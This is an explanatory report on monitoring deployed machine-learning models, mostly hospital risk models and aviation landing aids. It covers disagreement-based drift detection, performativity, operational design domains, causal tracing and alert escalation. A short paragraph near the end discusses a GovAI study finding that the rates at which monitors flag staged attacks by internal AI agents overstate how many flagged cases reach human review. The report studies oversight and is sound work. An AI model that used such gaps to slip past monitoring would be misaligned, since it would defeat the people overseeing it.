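Nguyen and colleagues' method, Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring (D3M), tests only whether a shift is harming the deployed model's performance, without estimating its error rate. The idea is to look for other models that were as accurate as the deployed model on the old data. If one of them disagrees with the deployed model much more on the new inputs than on the old ones, the old data can't establish which model is right, and the deployed model may be failing.

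Searching through all possible rivals would take too long, so D3M samples them. A neural network learns to turn inputs into features as usual, but its last layer produces a normal distribution over each class's score instead of a single score. The training objective rewards a high probability for the right class and penalizes distributions far from a standard normal. The model's official prediction, ȳ, is the class with the highest average probability over these distributions.

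Calibration follows, on held-out data from the same source as the training data. The team draws m inputs with replacement and needs no labels for them. For each input the software draws a set of scores, converts them to probabilities (a "temperature" setting makes these more or less even), and picks a class ŷ at random according to those probabilities. It does this K = 5,000 times and records the largest share of inputs on which the random picks differ from the official predictions:

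φ = max over k of (1/m) Σ 1{ŷ_i^(k) ≠ ȳ_i}.

Repeating the whole procedure for 1,000 resampled batches gives 1,000 values of φ, which show how much disagreement to expect when nothing has changed.

In use, the monitor collects m new inputs, computes φ in the same way, and raises an alarm if the value is at or above the 1 − α quantile of the calibration values. With α = 0.10, the value must be at or above about 900 of the 1,000 calibration values to raise an alarm. The device running the monitor doesn't need the training data, which matters to hospitals that aren't allowed to copy patient records to other devices.

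The sampling only roughly matches the idea behind it, because the software draws scores independently for each input, so no single rival model produced any given set of picks. The maximum then mostly reflects the model's average uncertainty, which makes D3M more like the confidence-based estimates than you would expect from its theory.

Three of the four test datasets are public, and models are known to do worse on each of them after the shift. In the heart disease data, the training patients come from Cleveland and Hungary, and the test patients come from Switzerland and Long Beach. CIFAR-10.1 is a set of 2,000 small photographs collected to resemble those in CIFAR-10. Camelyon17 contains microscope images of lymph nodes, with training images from some hospitals and test images from another. The table shows the share of batches of 50 new cases that set off an alarm, where higher is better.

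| Monitor | Heart disease | CIFAR-10.1 | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D3M | 69% | 74% | 99% |
| Detectron, which trains rival models during use | 82% | 83% | 96% |
| Uncertainty of an ensemble of networks | 64% | 68% | 82% |
| Classifier that tries to tell old data from new | 98% | 4% | 59% |
| MMD with a learned kernel | 27% | 5% | 69% |

D3M is good on all three datasets and best on one. Detectron does slightly better overall, but using it requires the training data and a lot of computation. The methods in the last two rows test only for shift, and on CIFAR-10.1 they raised alarms no more often than chance. With 200 cases per batch, D3M's detection rate was at least 99% on every dataset. With small batches it was erratic. On the heart data, the detection rate was 38% with 10 cases and 25% with 20, where the standard deviation between runs was 28 points.

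The death-risk model uses the fourth dataset, which has records of over 200,000 patients at seven hospitals. This is the only dataset that tests for false alarms under a harmless shift. In the half-years when the model kept its accuracy, D3M gave few false alarms, and fewer than the methods Nguyen and colleagues compared it with. They also trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52, then mixed in patients over 85, whose death rate was nearly ten times as high. Performance clearly fell, and all the methods, including D3M, detected the drop.

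Two details of the procedure make these results look better than an operator should expect. Nguyen and colleagues chose the settings partly by how well D3M detected the same shifts used in the test, which nobody can do for a failure that hasn't happened yet. They also counted only runs whose false alarm rate on unshifted data was below 10%, repeating the experiment until they had ten, so the detection figures exclude runs that failed this check. They reasonably suggest that a hospital could do the same check before release and recalibrate if the rate is too high.

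The paper also reports that the results are noisy and sensitive to the settings. The proofs concern an idealized version with two classes, and they require the correct label for each input to be the same before and after the shift, which rules out concept shift. D3M therefore can't distinguish world A from world B either. It also misses a harmful case within the theory. If the rivals already disagree with the deployed model at least as much on the old data as they ever can on the new, φ doesn't rise, and the detection rate stays near the false alarm rate however large the batch. A more accurate deployed model makes this less likely because it leaves less room for disagreement on the old data.

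### When acting on a prediction changes the outcome

Even labels that arrive on time can be misleading. Suppose a model flags 1,000 patients as likely to deteriorate, and 600 of them would do so without treatment. Its PPV is 60%. Doctors treat 800 of the 1,000, chosen at random, and treatment prevents half of the deteriorations. Then 240 treated and 120 untreated patients deteriorate, and the hospital's records show a PPV of 36%. The model is as accurate as before, but patients who avoid deterioration because of treatment look like false alarms in the records.

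Researchers call this *performativity*. Feng and colleagues show that it tends to make the PPV look too low and the NPV too high. The NPV looks too high because the patients doctors leave untreated are mostly low-risk. A monitor that doesn't account for performativity can raise false alarms about a good model and overlook a bad one. In other settings the action removes the label altogether, such as when a bank refuses a loan. Similarly, doctors who get a negative test result may not order the biopsy that would prove the test wrong.

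One remedy is to look only at untreated patients, whose outcomes nobody has altered. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, work out when this is valid. Untreated patients can't be used to track overall accuracy, because they are a skewed group and the skew changes as doctors come to trust the model more or less. But under either of two assumptions, the hospital can use them to detect changes in the proportion of patients who deteriorate at a given predicted risk, say 30%.

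The first assumption is that, among patients with the same predicted risk and the same recorded characteristics, a doctor's decision to treat is unrelated to what would happen without treatment. It fails if doctors act on something the records leave out, such as how ill a patient looks.

The second assumption allows for that, provided its effect stays constant over time. Suppose 30% of the patients in the 30% group would deteriorate without treatment, but only 22% of the untreated patients do, because doctors treat the ones who look worst. If the figure for untreated patients later rises to 32% and doctors still choose whom to treat in the same way, the risk in the whole group has also risen by 10 points, to 40%. The 8-point bias cancels out when the hospital compares the two periods.

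Feng and colleagues' monitor is a CUSUM chart that adds up the differences between untreated patients' outcomes and those predicted by a model fitted to earlier patients. To set the alarm threshold, the software repeatedly simulates outcomes as if nothing had changed and finds a level that the running total rarely exceeds. They applied the chart to a calculator for the risk of nausea and vomiting after surgery. When they left the calculator unchanged, the chart raised an alarm during the COVID-19 pandemic, whereas the risk estimates from a version they kept retraining stayed accurate.

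In simulations from the same 2022 paper, detection took much longer when doctors treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50% and the model's failure was concentrated among high-risk patients. Hardly any of those patients remained untreated. If doctors changed how they chose whom to treat just as the model failed, the chance of detection dropped by 30%. Feng and colleagues think that coincidence is unlikely, but doctors who gradually lose faith in a failing model could still cause a milder version of the problem.

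The 2023 work compares further remedies for the model that predicts returns to hospital, where the treatment is a follow-up appointment within five days. In one, the hospital assigns appointments partly at random, with known probabilities, and divides each outcome by the probability of the treatment that patient received, as in an audit that oversamples doubtful cases. If a high-risk patient has a 10% chance of going without an appointment, each such patient who goes without one counts ten times. A hospital that can't randomize can estimate these probabilities from its doctors' past decisions. It must assume that the records contain everything relevant to those decisions, and that every kind of patient has some chance of each treatment. The second assumption is less likely to hold when the model is better, because doctors follow its advice more closely.

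Another remedy avoids the weights by checking whether the predicted risks are too extreme in any subgroup, given the treatment each patient received. In 12 simulated settings, this check detected failures more reliably than the weighted versions of PPV and NPV, especially when the failure was small or affected few patients. The uncorrected chart was the quickest when the whole population changed, but only because its PPV had already fallen when the hospital began to use the model. In some other settings it was among the slowest. Randomization sped up the detection of failures among patients with appointments and slowed it among those without, because it moved patients into the group with appointments.

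Feng and colleagues conclude that the check for extreme risks, run on ordinary records without randomization, is a reasonable choice here. But it also reacts to a model whose risk estimates were slightly wrong from the start, so the hospital may have to recalibrate the model before it can interpret an alarm. The check still depends on the records containing all the information doctors acted on, which can't be confirmed from the records. Randomization removes that doubt, and a hospital might accept it for follow-up appointments. It could not randomly withhold antibiotics from patients with suspected sepsis, but where ethics permit, it might withhold the model's recommendation for a few randomly chosen patients and leave the decision to their doctors.

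## The case for monitoring the conditions of use

Error rates and drift statistics have to be compared with a standard, and the right standard depends on where the system is used and for what purpose. An average patient age of 79 is normal on a geriatric ward, but on a maternity ward it means something is badly wrong with the data. More statistics on age wouldn't settle which case applies. People who favour monitoring the conditions of use therefore want operators to start by writing down what should be normal for the system's setting and purpose.

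Written conditions can also avoid the argument about worlds A and B, which applies only to monitors that read only the inputs. Suppose a model predicts which ward patients will go to intensive care, and the intensive care unit tightens its admission rules. This is a concept shift, but no input statistic will change because the patients are the same as before. The version number of the admission policy will change, and a monitor that reads it can raise an alarm the same day, provided somebody has logged the policy.

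Software can check many conditions of use one case at a time, without needing a batch of data or any labels, before anyone acts on the prediction. These checks also relate directly to the system's purpose. The Australian government guidance page *Monitor* lists identifying outputs that don't fit a system's intended purpose as one aim of monitoring.

### What researchers use as context

Leest and colleagues set out their framework in a survey of how researchers have used context for monitoring. They first read across several fields to learn the different vocabularies, and collected 27 pilot studies. In July 2024 they searched three databases for peer-reviewed articles in English published from 2009 onwards. They then used a language model to measure how similar each title and abstract was to a description of machine-learning monitoring, and dropped the least similar. This filter kept 99% of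 the relevant papers in a set of 1,500 they had labelled by hand, though they had used the same set to choose the cut-off. After reading titles, abstracts and full texts, they were left with 94 studies.

All 94 works in the survey deal with context because the selection rules required it. The survey can therefore show which kinds of context researchers use, but not how often monitoring works better with context than without it.

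The framework describes each use of context along three dimensions:

- The *system element* it concerns. This may be part of the natural system (the process the model is meant to capture, and the outside or hidden influences on it) or of the technical system (the data pipeline, the software that runs the model, and the application that turns predictions into actions).
- The *aspect* of that element, which is its current state, its structure, or the properties it ought to have.
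- The *representation*, such as a number, a probability distribution, a logical rule, a diagram or a written note.

For the rule "age must be below 100", the element is the patient's or customer's age, the aspect is a property of valid data, and the representation is a logical rule. A team could also represent this knowledge as a probability distribution over ages, which would also help it detect an unusually high number of 95-year-olds.

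Leest and colleagues found 20 patterns, which they define as combinations that occur in at least three studies. The table shows seven of the main ones, with examples from finance, healthcare and driving.

| Kind of context | Example | Studies | Monitoring tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroups defined by a rule | Bank customers with large account families | 13 | Locating drift, bad data or errors |
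| Rules for valid data and outcomes | Default risk rises with missed payments | 11 | Validating data, spotting implausible predictions |
| Probability models of an event's effects | A pandemic changes the mix of patients | 11 | Detecting drift, estimating performance without labels |
| Measurements of outside conditions | Weather and light around a car | 10 | Explaining drift, recognizing unfamiliar conditions |
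| Results of the system's decisions | What an insurer pays on claims a model has classified | 10 | Checking the system's real effect |
| Diagrams of causes among features and outcomes | How scan settings affect clinical measurements | 7 | Tracing drift to its source |
| Limits on the final action | A car's permitted speed falls with rainfall | 5 | Keeping behaviour within agreed bounds |

Several of these overlap with the approaches already described. A rule for valid data is a schema that includes some knowledge of the subject, and the results of decisions are a kind of label. Measurements of outside conditions add the most to the other two approaches, because they can come from sources that aren't inputs to the model.

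### The operational design domain

Engineers of self-driving cars and aircraft systems write down the conditions under which they intend a system to work, and call this the *operational design domain* (ODD). While the system runs, a monitor compares the present situation with the ODD. *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) defines runtime monitoring similarly, as observing a system's current state to determine whether it meets specifications fixed in advance.

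*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to aircraft that use computer vision to land. It combines ODD monitors with two other kinds and uses a hypothetical landing aid to show how the three divide the work. In the example, a model finds the runway in the camera image and calculates the aircraft's position from it. The model's ODD requires daylight, visibility of at least 5 km, and a position within 4 km of one of 30 listed runways.

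- The ODD monitor works out the sun's height from the time and the aircraft's position. It takes the visibility from the airport's weather report and the distance from satellite navigation, and it disables the landing aid if any value is out of range.
- An out-of-distribution monitor compares each image with the training images. It might catch a smear of oil on the lens, which the ODD doesn't mention.
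- An out-of-model-scope monitor looks for anomalies in the model's internal states or outputs. If the runway seems to jump 50 metres sideways between two frames, the model has made a mistake, even in good weather and with an ordinary-looking image.

Many rules have to include time, since a single odd reading shouldn't take the landing aid away from the pilot. Let d be the distance in metres between the camera's estimate of the aircraft's position and the satellite estimate. The designers might require that whenever d stays above 20 for two seconds, the pilot has control within one more second. In temporal logic this is

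□( □[0,2] (d > 20) → ◇[0,3] handover ),

where □ means "at all times", □[0,2] means "throughout the next two seconds", and ◇[0,3] means "at some point in the next three seconds". Software can evaluate such a formula on live data. *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques* cites an adaptive cruise control system, tested in a driving simulator, whose monitor uses rules of this type.

The system also has to respond when a rule fails. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) describes a design in which the monitor reads trusted inputs and a switch hands control to a fallback, which here is the pilot. Engineers have to verify the monitor, the switch and the fallback to a higher standard than the model. That is a good reason not to use the camera for the ODD monitor. If the monitor judged visibility from the same processed images as the model, one software fault could disable both.

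Old readings can also cause false alarms. An aircraft landing at 70 metres per second travels 35 metres in half a second, so a satellite reading that is half a second old would break the 20-metre limit even when nothing is wrong.

Designers can look for the limits in simulation by varying the fog and the sun's height, recording where the model starts to miss runways, and setting the limits well short of that point. Leest and colleagues describe studies that developed monitors for self-driving cars this way. But a separate limit for each condition doesn't cover combinations. Five conditions at four levels each make 1,024 combinations, and nobody may have tested low sun on a wet runway, even though the sun and the rain are each within their limits.

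### From a sentence to measurable conditions

Outside transport, the intended use is often a sentence in a document that no software reads. To monitor it, a team has to turn it into *measurable conditions*, statements that logged data can show to be true or false. The following hospital, with its staff and all its numbers, is a constructed example. Its intended-use sentence is:

*Every four hours, the model estimates the risk that an adult on a general ward will need intensive care within 24 hours, so that an outreach nurse can review the patients at highest risk.*

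The team asks what has to be true for each phrase in the sentence to hold. "Adult" and "general ward" limit who the patients are. "Every four hours" depends on the model having recent measurements. "Will need intensive care" depends on "need" keeping the same meaning. "Can review" depends on the nurse having time.

For each assumption, the team looks for a variable that the hospital already logs. If there is none, the team either starts logging one or records that the assumption is unchecked. It then sets a threshold and writes down the reason so that a later colleague can judge whether it still applies. Finally, the team agrees on an owner and a response before the first alarm.

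| Assumption | Logged variable | Threshold | Reason for the threshold | Owner | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The patient is an adult | Age at scoring | Any score below 18 or above 110 years | The training data had no children, and ages above 110 are nearly always errors | Admissions data manager | Withhold the score, check the record |
| The patient is on a general ward | Ward code at scoring | Any score outside 14 listed wards | The team tested the model only on these wards | Clinical lead for the model | Withhold scores until the team has tested the model there |
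| The measurements are recent | Age of the oldest vital sign | More than 6 hours for one patient, or for over 5% of patients in a day | Nurses measure every 4 hours, and on normal days 2% of patients exceed 6 hours | Nursing data lead | Withhold the score. If many are late, check the data feed, then staffing |
| The nurse can see everyone the model flags | Patients flagged per 8-hour shift | More than 24 | A review takes 20 minutes | Outreach manager | Call a second nurse. If it recurs, reconsider the cut-off for flagging |
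| "Need intensive care" means what it meant in training | Version of the unit's admission policy | Any change | A new policy changes the outcome even if the patients stay the same | Intensive care director | Retest the model on cases under the new policy |

The check needs an upper age limit because the logged age can differ from the true age. If the admissions software fills in a missing birth date as 1 January 1900, a six-year-old is recorded as 126 and passes a check that has only a minimum age.

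The 5% threshold allows for random variation. If the hospital scores 400 patients a day and 2% normally have late measurements, the daily figure has a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points, so 5% is more than four standard deviations above normal. A threshold of 3% would give a false alarm on roughly one day in 16. These figures assume that patients are independent, but late measurements cluster on short-staffed wards, so the real variation is larger. The team should therefore run the rule on last year's logs before switching it on.

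A replay might also show that the limit of 24 flagged patients, which leaves the nurse no time for breaks, is unrealistic. If the rule would have fired on 60 shifts last year, the hospital has a staffing problem that can be found without a monitor.

The table can't cover the part of the sentence about whether the model estimates the risk correctly, because measuring its errors requires labels. A broken condition also doesn't prove that the model is wrong. The model might work well on a fifteenth ward, but nobody has tested it there. Withholding scores on that ward protects patients from an untested model but may also deny them a correct warning. If the doctors on an unlisted ward prefer, the hospital could instead show the score with a caution.

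### Thresholds for subgroups

A single alarm limit on the share of patients flagged can be wrong for nearly everyone in the hospital. Suppose the model normally flags 5% of patients under 50 and 20% of patients over 80. An alarm set at 12% would sound every week for the older group, but would not sound if the younger group's rate doubled to 10%. With 200 younger and 150 older patients a week, limits set three standard deviations above each group's own average would be about 10% for the younger group and 30% for the older group.

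The groups can be defined by the model's inputs or by other attributes. Banks and hospitals may deliberately keep gender or ethnicity out of a model, but Leest and colleagues note that a monitor can still use these attributes to compare error rates between groups.

Tracking metrics by subgroup also helps to explain an alarm. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven focus groups with 37 practitioners, mostly from banks, financial technology firms and online shops. Teams in four of the seven sessions tracked their metrics this way. In one incident, a team's predictions shifted in every subgroup, with more false positives in some and more false negatives in others. The team took this as a sign of an internal fault, because a holiday or a sales campaign would normally affect only some groups, and found that an upstream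 system had failed. The inference isn't certain, since an external event such as a pandemic can also affect every group at once.

### Rules for expected events

People who know the business, such as the marketing team or the ward sister, expect many shifts that the engineer on call doesn't know about. One practitioner in the focus groups described a model that adapted to a temporary event during retraining and then performed worse once the event was over.

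The simplest remedy is a shared calendar. Its entries are more useful if they also state which variables are expected to change, by how much and until when. For the hospital, an entry might read: "From December to February, expect the weekly mean age to be between 64 and 72. Hold back the age alarm while the mean stays in that range, and leave all other monitors on." If the mean reaches 75, or is still 68 in April, the alarm sounds as usual.

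Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2024), in *Expert-Driven Monitoring of Operational ML Models*, propose a way to recognize events automatically. Experts write a scenario for each event they can foresee, giving its likely effect on the features, how certain they are of that effect, how common the event is, how long it lasts and, optionally, what to do about it. When a drift alarm sounds, software calculates how well each scenario M explains the recent data D:

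P(M|D) ∝ P(M) × P(D|M).

P(M) is the expert's view of how likely the event is, and P(D|M) is the probability of the data under the scenario, averaged over the expert's uncertainty. The software then compares each scenario with a reference model built from the training data. When the prior probabilities are equal, this comparison is the Bayes factor, the ratio of the two values of P(D|M).

An invented example shows how much the expert's certainty matters. The hospital's patients have a mean age of 62, with a standard deviation of 18 years. This week's 100 patients average 67, and the mean of 100 randomly drawn patients would have a standard error of 1.8 years. The table shows the Bayes factor for three experts who each wrote a scenario for the flu season.

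| Expert's estimate of the mean age | Stated uncertainty (standard deviation) | Bayes factor against "no change" |
|---|---|---|
| 68 | 1 year | 37 |
| 75 | 1 year | 0.02 |
| 75 | 5 years | 5.2 |

The second and third experts make the same error, but the third admits to being unsure, so the scenario just passes the threshold of 5 that Leest and colleagues used in their test. In their simulations too, accurate and confident estimates identified scenarios best, and poor estimates could still work if the experts had stated enough uncertainty. Leest and colleagues leave open whether real experts can judge their own uncertainty that well, and they plan workshops with practitioners to find out.

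A high Bayes factor also doesn't prove that the event has happened. A data fault that drops the records of younger patients would raise the mean age just as the flu does. The software can only choose among the scenarios it has, so I would use it to suggest explanations to an engineer before letting it trigger a response. The paper allows for both uses. The response depends heavily on the type of event. The team might bring back an earlier version of the model for a recurring event, or use a simpler model until a short one has passed.

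### Tracing an alarm through a causal map

When no known event explains an alarm, someone has to find the cause. One team in the focus groups spent "a pretty busy two weeks" tracing extra false positives back through several stages to a configuration change at the point where data entered the system.

*Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos et al., 2025) proposes drawing the routes a shift could take in advance. A causal map has a node for each quantity and an arrow from each cause to its effect. Each node has a mechanism, P(X_j | PA_j), which is the distribution of the quantity X_j given its direct causes PA_j. If a quantity shifts, either its causes have shifted or its own mechanism has changed.

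To separate the two, take an invented case in which the hospital's model flags 17% of patients this month, up from 9.5%. Emergency admissions have risen from 30% to 40% of patients. The model used to flag 20% of emergency patients and now flags 35%, while for other patients the figure is still 5%. Software can combine old and new mechanisms to see what each would have done alone:

- With only the new mix of patients, the rate would be 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 5% = 11%.
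- With only the new flagging rates, it would be 0.3 × 35% + 0.7 × 5% = 14%.

The mix therefore adds 1.5 points if it changes first and 3 points if it changes second. The *Shapley value* is the average over all possible orders, which gives 2.25 points for the mix and 5.25 for the flagging rates, adding up to the full rise of 7.5 points. Most of the rise comes from a change in how often the system flags a given kind of patient, and the rest comes from a busier emergency department.

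The search then goes through up to three views of the map.

1. The top view shows only the final output of each subsystem, such as the features, the risk scores and the alerts. If the features are stable and the scores have shifted, the alarm goes to the team that runs the model. If the features have shifted, it goes first to the data team.
2. The data team opens a view of its own pipeline, which includes settings and the time of each table's last update. Here it finds that the emergency department's new blood analyser reports lactate in milligrams per decilitre instead of millimoles per litre, which makes every value nine times as high. The search ends, and the team repairs the feed instead of retraining the model.
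3. If the shift is already present in the first data to enter the pipeline, and no internal fault explains it, the team turns to a view of the outside world. An outbreak might account for it. If no outside factor on the map does, the cause stays unknown.

The result depends on the accuracy of the map. If older patients have arrived among the emergency cases and the map omits age, the calculation will wrongly attribute the change to the flagging rates. Computation is also a limit. 20 mechanisms can combine in about a million ways, which is one reason each view shows only a few variables. The full method also needs to trace individual records from their source to the final decision, but current tools mostly trace tables and columns.

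The 2025 paper sets out a plan and contains no experiments. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, lists less unnecessary retraining among the benefits such maps can bring, but this is unproven so far. Leest and colleagues themselves call for controlled tests on simulated systems, followed by case studies.

Simpler measures might provide part of the benefit. A practitioner in the focus groups said their team recorded every configuration version but didn't automatically compare those records with the alarms. A chart that marks version changes on the same time axis as the predictions would provide that comparison. The team also got fewer false alarms by acting only when several signals changed together, such as a feature's share of missing values and the distribution of predictions.

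### Unwritten conditions, stale maps and arbitrary limits

A monitor of this kind checks only the conditions somebody wrote down. The hospital's table doesn't include the brand of thermometer, so all five conditions still hold if a new brand reads half a degree low. Teams can add a condition after each incident and search past drops in performance for events worth recording. They can also derive conditions from data, which is the subject of *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026). None of these methods helps the first time a new kind of failure occurs, so an operator still needs general monitors on the data and some labels, just as the landing aid needs its out-of-distribution monitor.

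Maps and lists also go out of date, and an old map can mislead an engineer who trusts it. Software can keep part of a map current. In two of the seven focus groups, teams had graphs of their data pipelines that their scheduling tools drew automatically, and one team used its graph to find the filter that had cut its sample. No tool automatically draws the links between flu, staffing and admissions, so people have to review that part, and an expiry date on every condition would at least prompt them to do it.

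The complaint that thresholds are arbitrary is also partly right. Engineers often set rules by personal judgment, such as an alert when the share of premium accounts changes by more than ten percent, and Leest and colleagues report in their survey that the reasoning may be recorded only in chat messages or private notes. But statistical thresholds don't always have a better basis, as the history of the PSI's 0.25 threshold shows. With a limit of 24 patients per shift, anyone can check the arithmetic and dispute the 20 minutes allowed for each patient. If a threshold rests only on the team's judgment, the entry should include that too.

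The most serious weakness is the lack of evidence that context improves monitoring. Leest and colleagues say in their survey that nobody has evaluated or compared how well their 20 patterns work, so the counts measure researchers' interest. Their focus groups suggest that practice is much simpler than the research. Teams in two sessions had documented rules for valid values. One of these teams expects about 5% of its predictions to be positive and treats a jump to 20% as a clear sign of trouble. In five sessions, much of the knowledge of what counts as correct was unwritten, and colleagues complained when they noticed odd outputs. In production, no participant used probability models of events, written playbooks or causal graphs of features and outcomes.

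That could mean that these methods aren't worth the effort, or that they are too new or too expensive to have spread. Seven sessions aren't enough to tell which, particularly since the researchers relied on participants' accounts and didn't inspect dashboards or incident records. Researchers could test the methods directly by giving two groups of engineers the same simulated faults, but only one group a causal map, and comparing how long each group takes to find the cause and how often it chooses the wrong repair. Hospitals can adopt the simple checks without waiting for such a test. Withholding scores for children takes only a few lines of code, and the reason for doing so doesn't depend on any statistics about drift.

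## The case for reporting routes that reach someone who can act

After the hospital's data team traces the extra flags to the new blood analyser, someone still has to fix the fault. The laboratory controls the analyser's settings, and only the clinical lead for the model can withhold its scores. Until one of them hears about the problem, understands it and acts, nurses will keep reviewing the wrong patients. A *reporting route* is a fixed path that carries a signal with specified contents to a person with the duty and the power to act on it. Proponents of reporting routes would build them before improving the monitors.

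If the hospital scores 400 patients a day, the faulty lactate values add about 24 flagged patients a day, and reviewing them at 20 minutes each takes eight hours of nurses' time. If the monitor needs two days to raise the alarm and the hospital then takes twelve days to respond, the fault causes 14 × 24 = 336 unnecessary reviews. Halving the monitor's detection time would prevent 24 of them, while a reporting route that cut the response from twelve days to two would prevent 240.

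The same route serves monitors of data, errors and conditions of use. It can also carry warnings that no monitor produces, such as a nurse's remark that the model keeps flagging people who look well. Setting it up takes a list of names, deputies and phone numbers, which costs much less than 1,200 labelled scans, but it is easy to leave out. Rao and colleagues quote one participant in NIST's workshops who found it unclear what the plan was after someone detected an anomaly, and another who asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?"

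A message can reach the right person and still fail if that person misreads it, as Cloudflare's engineers did when they mistook their outage for an attack.

### What the log and the alert have to contain

The reporting route starts with the log. For each score, the hospital's software should record the time, the ward, the input values with their units, the versions of the model and the data pipeline, the score, and what the nurse did next. Without the units, nobody could later tell the faulty lactate values from truly high ones. The appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* also recommends logging expected outputs, users' changes and breaches of performance targets, and deciding who may read the logs. Someone must also be able to find the logs. According to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, most mid-sized companies have record-keeping policies but often lack proof that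 the policies cover a particular AI system or that anyone knows how to retrieve its logs.

An alert is a message to a particular person, so it should contain what that person needs in order to decide. "PSI of feature 114 = 0.31" may be enough for an engineer, who can look up feature 114. The clinical lead can do nothing with it. An alert to the clinical lead might read:

> Since 08:00 on Tuesday the deterioration model has flagged 35% of emergency patients, up from 20%. That is about 24 extra patients a day, and nurses may be seeing them ahead of sicker ones. Other patients are unaffected. Lactate readings from the emergency department are nine times their usual level. We suspect the new analyser, which went live on Tuesday, and have asked the laboratory to check its units. You can switch off scores for emergency patients in the meantime. Please ring the data desk with your decision by 14:00.

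The clinical lead can use the number of patients to weigh the fault against the harm of switching the scores off. Staff can use the start time to work out whose scores to recheck, and because the fault is limited to emergency patients, nobody has to suspend the model on every ward. The alert also separates what the team has observed from what it suspects, which might have helped at Cloudflare.

Software can fill in an alert's numbers at once, but an engineer may need hours to trace them to the analyser. The team should therefore send a first alert without a cause and a second when the cause is known, because waiting for a complete alert delays the response.

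### Severity, deadlines and escalation

If the hospital's monitors produce 40 signals a day and each takes 15 minutes to check, checking them all takes ten hours a day. The engineer on call therefore needs to sort them quickly, which is called triage. The engineer first asks whether each signal is real and whether it could be hurting anyone now, and looks for the cause later.

Severity should depend on the possible harm. A PSI of 0.5 on a feature that the model hardly uses can wait, but a single score for a child may not. The hospital's levels, which are again constructed, might look like this:

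| Level | When it applies | Who decides | Time to respond | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A patient has come to harm or could within hours | Duty medical director | 15 minutes | Software withholds the scores, and nurses use the bedside chart |
| 2 | Scores are wrong, but staff can work around them | Clinical lead for the model | 4 hours | The deputy gets the call, then the duty medical director |
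| 3 | An input, output or condition is out of range, and nobody knows why | Head of the data team | 2 working days | The signal moves to level 2 |
| 4 | The change has a known, harmless cause | Engineer on call | End of the week | The signal moves to level 3 |

The lactate signal would start at level 3, as an unexplained rise in flagged patients, and move to level 2 when the engineer found the wrong values. Anyone should be able to raise a level, while lowering one should take a second person, because a needless call usually costs less than a missed emergency. (If there are too many needless calls, people may stop answering them, but that is an empirical matter about how staff respond to alerts.)

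The last column describes *escalation*, which means passing an unanswered alert to someone else. If the clinical lead and the deputy each miss one alert in ten for unrelated reasons, they will both miss the same alert only one time in a hundred. But if both rely on the same paging system, an outage will cause both to miss the alert, so the deputy needs to be reached through a different channel.

At level 1, the software acts if no person does. This is sensible only where staff have a safe fallback, because a false alarm would deprive patients of correct warnings they need. The hospital also has to agree to it in advance, because an engineer who sees the fault at night but has no authority over a clinical tool can only keep calling for someone who does.

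Finally, whoever raised the signal should hear what came of it. A nurse who reports odd scores and never gets an answer has little reason to report the next ones. The team can also use the records of closed signals, which include each cause and decision, to see how many alerts were genuine and adjust its thresholds, though these records won't show how many failures the monitors missed.

### How losses multiply

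Suppose a monitor flags 90% of failures. A filter, which exists to remove probable false alarms, keeps 70% of the failures that the monitor flagged, and human reviewers recognise 80% of those they see. The whole route then catches

0.90 × 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.504,

or about 50% of failures, even though none of the three stages looks bad by itself. Perfecting one stage at a time gives the following results.

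| Improvement | Share of failures caught |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| The monitor flags every failure | 56% |
| Reviewers recognise every failure they see | 63% |
| The filter keeps every failure | 72% |

Improving only the monitor would gain six percentage points at most. Simply removing the filter may not help either, because reviewers would have to check all the false alarms and would probably recognise fewer of the real failures among them.

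Multiplying the rates is exact only if each rate is measured on the cases that survive the stage before. If the hospital tests its reviewers on everything the monitor flags, the share of failures the route catches also depends on which cases the reviewers miss. The route catches 63% of failures if they miss only faint cases that the filter would have dropped anyway, but 45% if they miss only cases that the filter keeps. The team can't calculate this share from three separate tests, so it has to test the route from end to end.

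Companies seldom publish such a test. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a study by GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI), examines what AI companies disclose about monitoring the agents they use internally. It finds that the published rates at which monitors flag staged attacks do not show how many flagged cases reach human review, because later filters can discard them. In the example above, a company could truthfully publish the 90% figure.

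The hospital could test its own route with a drill. On a quiet day, the team feeds lactate values in the wrong units into a copy of the model that is isolated from patient care, and times how long it takes for the clinical lead's phone to ring. Twenty drills with different faults would give only a rough estimate of how often the route works. If ten succeeded, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 28% to 72%. But each failed drill would also show the stage at which the signal was lost.

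### What each organisation can see

The example so far has everyone working in one building, but the hospital probably bought its model from a vendor, which may have built it on another company's model and rented a third company's servers. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) describes who holds which information along such a chain. The company that hosts a model processes the requests and can count them, the company that built the application sees how people use it, and the effects appear among the users and the people around them. Customers often expect their vendors to keep data confidential, so much of this information is not shared.

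Organisations that use a system have to report problems to its vendor because one organisation may have too few cases to see a pattern. Suppose that each of 40 hospitals normally averages one patient a month whose deterioration the model misses, and that after an update each has three. A hospital would have three or more in about 8% of months by chance alone, so none of them has much reason for alarm. If they all report to the vendor, it sees 120 cases where it expected 40, which would almost never happen by chance. The vendor then has to warn the hospitals, because only they can stop using the scores.

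NIST's study is the best available account of how well this works. Rao and colleagues held three online workshops in April and May 2025. The first two had 33 experts from federal agencies and 26 from outside government, and the third had 157 attendees from the NIST AI Consortium. (The published total is "over 250", although these figures add up to 216.) They also reviewed 87 papers, starting with 23 and following citations to find the rest. Two reviewers sorted the workshop statements into themes. Nobody recorded the sessions, so the quotations come from notes. This kind of study can show what troubles practitioners, but not how common each problem is.

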